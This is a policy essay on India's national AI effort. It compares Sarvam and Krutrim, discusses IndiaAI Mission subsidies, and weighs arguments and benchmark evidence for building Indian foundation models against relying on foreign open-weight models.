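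On 30 July Sarvam announced plans for a model with more than a trillion parameters. It said it would build the model from scratch in India and charge a fifth of what global rivals do, according to Kanchwala in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. DoNews' *印度Sarvam AI宣布研发万亿参数AI模型* (2026), an automatically written Chinese news brief, gives a target of six months, which would be the end of January 2027. In mid-November the company still planned to launch the model "soon", for work such as coding, cybersecurity and biology.

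On the day of Raghavan's speech, Sarvam also opened Token Factory, a service that lets businesses use several models and pay by the token. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists Sarvam's own 105B model alongside Google's Gemma and the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, all running on GPUs in India. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes the angry reaction to a supposed champion of Indian AI selling Chinese models.

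Kumar replied that Sarvam had obtained the GPUs for this service privately and that many Indian companies need their data to stay in the country. webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) reports that Krishnan said on 25 November that the government had found no misuse of its support. That seems right as a matter of accounting. The service also keeps conversations in India, as Raghavan asked. But it uses a foreign model despite his warning about relying on them, which suggests that Sarvam's customers want things its own model can't yet do.

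### Krutrim and Sarvam compared

| | Krutrim | Sarvam |
|---|---|---|
| Main private funding | $50 million from investors in 2024, then money from Aggarwal | $234 million in June 2026 |
| Mission support | None known | Subsidised GPU time with a full cost of ₹246.7 crore |
| Largest model known to be trained from scratch | 7 billion parameters | 105 billion parameters |
| Openness | Published some models, with few downloads | Open weights under Apache 2.0 |
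| Customers | Ola companies; says it has more than 25 large outside customers | Businesses; projects with the national identity authority, Odisha and Tamil Nadu |
| Business in late 2026 | Cloud services and GPU rental | Its own models, voice agents and hosting of other developers' models |

Public computing power may not fully explain the difference between Sarvam and Krutrim. It helped Sarvam go from adapting a French model to training its own with ten times the computation Krutrim had used, but Krutrim seems to have had enough money to do the same. The ₹2,000 crore Aggarwal announced in early 2025 was eight times the full cost of Sarvam's GPU time. At ₹138 per GPU-hour, the main training of both Sarvam models would have cost only about ₹12 crore. The government may also have picked Sarvam because it was already the stronger team, in which case some of its success would have come anyway.

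Timing helped Sarvam a little. Its 105-billion-parameter model uses a memory-saving design that the Chinese company DeepSeek published, and its reinforcement learning also builds on DeepSeek's work. Krutrim trained its 7-billion-parameter model before much of this work was well known, but it could have read the same papers in 2025, and it applied to the Mission in the same round as Sarvam.

The evidence is better for focus and staff. Krutrim took on too much at once, kept changing its plans and lost many senior people. Sarvam's founders came from Indian-language research and spent their public GPU time on models. Some of this evidence comes from unnamed former staff of one company, who may have had grievances. Sarvam is now broadening its work too. It is working with Odisha on a 50-megawatt computing centre and has hired the former head of Google Cloud in India as president, which Business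 Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) presents as a shift in its priorities.

The effect of ownership is harder to judge. Aggarwal's control allowed him to keep funding Krutrim when investors wouldn't, and it gave the company a ready customer in Ola. It may also have made it easier for him to change direction every few months. Sarvam has several outside investors who could object to such changes, but there is no public evidence that they did.

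Two companies are too few to separate these causes properly. Most likely, cheap GPUs let Sarvam's capable, fairly focused team work at a scale it couldn't otherwise have afforded. Cheap GPUs would probably have helped Krutrim much less.

### Is Sarvam typical?

Sarvam received unusually generous public support. According to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI*, Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore subsidy was the largest the Mission had granted when the government had selected only four companies. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026, an average of about 39,000 hours each. Sarvam's award of GPU-hours was more than 400 times that average. It also exceeded the total for all 237 projects, so that total probably excludes the awards for foundation models.

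Only BharatGen is known to have received more than Sarvam. Its ₹988.6 crore is four times the full cost of Sarvam's GPU time and about half of the ₹1,971 crore that Sachdeva gives as the budget for model building. If Sarvam's support came from the same budget, about ₹736 crore is left for the other ten organisations, an average of ₹74 crore each. Some are building small models and need less, but others are building large ones. Soket, for example, promised a model with 120 billion parameters.

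BharatGen will test whether public money is enough on its own. It has far more public funding than Sarvam had, and its goal of a trillion parameters is also Sarvam's next goal. BharatGen presented new models at the February summit, but in April Artificial Analysis still described Sarvam's two models as the largest that anyone in India had trained from scratch. The government had selected BharatGen only the previous September, so this isn't a failure on its part.

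In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that the government has been picking champions without building an industry around them. They think Sarvam's decision to host Chinese models is a consequence. The size of the awards supports part of their criticism. Two of the 12 organisations may have nearly two-thirds of the model budget, and one of those two has also attracted $234 million from private investors.

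## Whether India should build its own foundation models

Many people who want India to do well in AI think the government should not pay for foundation models. The best known is Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of the IT services company Infosys and the main figure behind Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. He told a Meta event in October 2024 that "our goal should not be to build one more LLM," according to Infinity Compliance's *‘Let the big boys in the Valley do it’*. He would leave that to Silicon Valley companies with billions to spend. *Let the big boys in Silicon Valley build LLMs* (Agarwal, 2024) quotes him as adding that India would use those companies' models to generate training data and quickly build small models of its own.

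Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he still saw India's opportunity in applications for farming, health care and education. The Wadhwani Foundation's *India’s pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)* argues more narrowly that training from scratch is the wrong focus for the government because of the cost and the speed of change.

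### The case for applications

Sceptics mainly argue that India could put the same money and people to better use. An engineer who spends a year training a model slightly worse than a free one has made nothing that a farmer or nurse can use, but could have adapted the free model to answer questions in Odia about crop disease. When a better free model comes out, the engineer can reuse the data and software with it, whereas a national model loses much of its value.

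Nilekani's plan has also become easier to carry out. Nvidia and AI4Bharat, the project where Sarvam's founders worked, have published about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, translated from English documents (*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, 2026). For 12 of the languages, they used Google's open-weight model Gemma 4. The dataset is larger than all the text Krutrim used to train its 7-billion-parameter model, and anyone can download it.

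The government's economists largely agree with Nilekani. In the Economic Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, published in January 2026, they argue that catching up with the leading models would be too expensive. They recommend small models for particular jobs, which could run on phones and ordinary computers.

The economists object to making large models the centrepiece of policy, but their argument leaves room for funding some. They expect the current attempts to train large models to give Indian engineers valuable know-how, and they call "passive consumption" the riskiest position of all.

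Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models* replies directly to Nilekani, arguing that useful models depend more on innovation than on endless resources. Sarvam's fairly cheap training runs support this. But even a cheap model may not be worth building if a better one is free.

### Fewer teams

A middle position is that India should fund models but back two or three teams instead of 12. Much of the cost of a first large model is in learning how to make one, and 12 teams may each pay to learn many of the same things. About ₹74 crore is left for each of the smaller winners. At Sarvam's price, that would buy about 5.4 million GPU-hours, less than a third of what Sarvam received. That is plenty for a speech or medical model but not much for one with 120 billion parameters.

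The difficulty is choosing which teams to fund. In early 2024 the obvious choice would have been Krutrim, India's first AI unicorn. It would be safer to give many teams small awards first and keep large ones for teams whose models do well in independent tests. The Mission already releases money by milestone, so this would not need a new system.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan would judge the policy by the depth of the whole industry, including the companies that run models for others, rather than by how many firms the government selects. They are right that a model is of little use without such companies, but dividing the training budget more evenly would not create them.

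### Do Indian models handle Indian languages better?

The case for building Indian models is harder to make because they are not clearly the best in Indian languages. Independent evidence so far mostly favours foreign models, although comparison is hard because Indian developers report results on different tests, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

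Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, compiled 3,471 short factual questions about India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted them from school textbooks, exam guides and reference books, and three people reviewed them. The models had to answer from memory, and another AI model marked the answers. Jain and colleagues also translated the questions and compared Sarvam's 30B model with the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. These are some of the results:

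| Language | Gemma 4 31B | Sarvam 30B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.2% | 48.7% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 38.6% |
| Gujarati | 58.1% | 40.7% |
| Marathi | 60.7% | 35.0% |

Gemma also led in six other Indian languages, but those scores are less trustworthy because they look more like estimates than counts of correct answers. The gap between its scores in any two languages is nearly the same in every subject, which is rare in real results. Some scores also look impossible. For example, no whole number of correct answers to 233 art questions gives the 69.3% reported for Assamese.

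The comparison also puts Sarvam at a disadvantage. Its 30B model uses only 2.4 billion parameters per token, while Gemma uses nearly all of its 31 billion and so does more than ten times as much computation. Jain and colleagues did not test Sarvam's 105B model.

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models understand what people imply without saying it, using 578 items written by native speakers of Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one item, a Tamil mother tells departing guests to wet their hands and go, which is an invitation to stay and eat. None of the models understood it, and Sarvam's took it as advice about hygiene. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma 4 31B averaged 86% and Sarvam's model 77%.

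Sarvam's model came first or tied for first in every category of the Hindi multiple-choice questions, but it answered only about three more of them correctly than Gemma did. It did much worse than Gemma at translating into English, partly because of a Malayalam score so far below its scores in the other languages that a technical fault seems possible.

Some results are better for Indian models. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) ranks Sarvam-M first among five open-weight models, with 74.4% against 72.1% for the older Gemma 2. But most of the scores differ in steps of 10 or 20 points, which suggests that each is based on only a few questions. Sarvam-M is also built on a French model, so its success is little evidence of how well an Indian model trained from scratch would do.

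*IndicDBBench* (2026), which tests how well models turn questions into database queries, gives somewhat stronger evidence. Sarvam 105B's accuracy was 7.0 points lower on average in five Indian languages than in English, compared with a drop of 18.6 points for Gemma 3 27B, an earlier Google model. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini lost only 6.1 points, so a model doesn't have to be made in India to be this consistent across languages.

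Indian developers do best in speech recognition. In *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), Sarvam's speech system and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both got 14.5% of Hindi words wrong, while in Assamese Sarvam got 19.1% wrong and Gemini 23.2%. IndicConformer, a specialised Indian speech model, made fewer errors than either in both languages. These results support the sceptics' preference for small specialised models, but also show that Indian teams can beat Google at speech recognition, which many Indians need.

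Sarvam's 105B model would change the overall picture only if it beat current open-weight models by a clear margin on questions written by native speakers, in several languages. It probably has the best chance in smaller languages, which foreign companies have less reason to work on. Any lead may not last, though. *Introducing IndQA* reports that OpenAI's models have improved significantly in Indian languages but still have a lot of room to improve.

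### Do they reflect Indian values?

A model can write good Hindi and still think like an American. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six Indian models, including Krutrim-2 and Sarvam-M, with six global ones. One test used 94 questions from Pew's international opinion surveys on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they measured how similar the model's spread of answers was to each country's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then calculated its tilt:

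tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

Tilt runs from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). No model had a statistically significant tilt towards India. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, further towards the United States than the Mistral model it was built on. Krutrim-2 also tilted towards the United States.

The Indian models did no better on customs. Sarvam-M judged Indian etiquette correctly 35% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while the Mistral model it was built on scored 61%. The test had only 29 Indian questions, but the drop is large.

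Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write short essays, most of them with suggestions from an AI model. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. The model also suggested a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. Telling the model that the writer was Indian corrected its choice of subjects, but its descriptions stayed generic.

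Most of the Indian models in the study were foreign models fine-tuned on Indian text, some of it translated from English. The results therefore also count against fine-tuning foreign models, the approach the sceptics favour. Krutrim-2 may be an exception, since Agarwal and colleagues thought Krutrim had trained it from scratch, though they were not certain. They suspect the underlying problem is a shortage of text by Indians about their own lives, which Nvidia and AI4Bharat's translated collection does not fix.

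Training from scratch has not obviously helped either. In Jain and colleagues' test, Sarvam's 30B model, trained from scratch, answered 36% of the Hindi questions on culture correctly, compared with 70% for Gemma. But the test measures knowledge, and a model can describe a custom correctly without its answers reflecting the values behind that custom.

It is also unclear how closely a model should match public opinion. In the Pew data, 53% of Indians said military rule would be a good way to govern the country, while Sarvam-M gave a 98% probability to the answer "very bad". Few people would want a government chatbot to recommend military rule because most survey respondents favored it. Local knowledge is more clearly useful for questions about manners or weddings.

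A good next test would be to fine-tune Gemma on Sarvam's Indian data and give it the same questions as Sarvam's 105B model. If only the Sarvam model came close to the answers Indians give, culture would be a reason to pay for training from scratch. If both did, the money should go into collecting better Indian text.

### Could foreign suppliers cut India off?

The worry about access gained the most support in 2026. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes. Those organisations could use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. In June, Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) reported that an American government restriction on advanced AI had strengthened Raghavan's case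 against Nilekani's.

A national model would not have helped an Indian bank that wanted Anthropic's Mythos model in April, because India had nothing comparable. The bank would have needed a deal with Anthropic. A national model is more useful if a foreign company suddenly withdraws an ordinary service that Indian offices rely on, but a foreign model that India has already downloaded would serve the same purpose.

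Much depends on whether developers keep releasing good open-weight models. Some of the best are Chinese, and on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These controls would be milder than a ban, but officials could refuse a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

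India could also turn to Google, OpenAI or Mistral, which all publish open weights. Even if every supplier stopped, the models already in India would keep working, though they would slowly fall behind. India would have some time to respond, but could do so only if it still had people who knew how to train a large model. This is probably the best argument for keeping at least one or two teams in practice. It also fits the view in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (Srinivasan, 2026) that India need not win the model race as long as nobody can switch off its AI.

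The sceptics would lose their main fallback, new open models from abroad, if China refused licences for its next large ones and American companies stopped publishing theirs. If strong open models are still appearing in three or four years, India will have spent a lot of money on protection it did not need.

### Cost and pace

The Mission's budget is about $1.1 billion over five years. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), or the equivalent of the Mission's budget about every two days. Much of Amazon's money goes on data centres for paying customers, so these figures don't show what each spends on training models. Still, the Mission's budget is clearly too small to put India at the frontier of AI.

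Many uses, such as translating a form or answering a farmer's call, don't require one of the world's best models. But Google's Gemma can do many of these jobs too, and it is free to download. To be worth its cost, a national model has to beat the best free model that costs about the same to run, or offer something that model lacks. Free models also keep improving, so India would have to pay for a new model every year or so to keep up.

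Sales on Sarvam's Token Factory, where its own model competes with foreign ones, could help settle this. If many customers pay for Sarvam's model when no government rule requires it, the sceptics have underestimated demand for it. If nearly all choose the foreign models, Nilekani was probably right.

### What if the chips are Nvidia's?

Indian self-reliance in AI has long involved buying foreign chips. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) lists a possible $1.2 billion purchase of GPUs among the government's plans. If the United States stopped selling them, the chips already in India would keep working for years, and they would run downloaded foreign models as well as they run Indian ones. The advantage of a national programme over downloading foreign models is that it produces people who can build the next model. The Economic Survey calls their know-how "underground knowledge", which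 people seldom write down and mostly learn by doing.

Those people would still need chips. The economists simulated ten years of data-centre growth in India and found that companies first struggled to raise money, then spent most of the period waiting for GPUs. Cheaper finance only meant that they started waiting sooner. The result partly reflects the economists' assumption that access to GPUs was partly a matter of luck, and they call the simulation a stress test, not a forecast. But it does point to a weakness in the Mission, because subsidising GPU rental does nothing to increase the world's supply.

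Under an embargo, India could still train models the size of Sarvam's two until its chips wore out. If the main training of those models took about 900,000 GPU-hours, the 4,096 chips Sarvam had could repeat it in about nine days. This independence would be worth much less if useful models came to need a hundred times as much computation. It would be worth more if an Indian team could train a competitive model on chips that the US government does not control.
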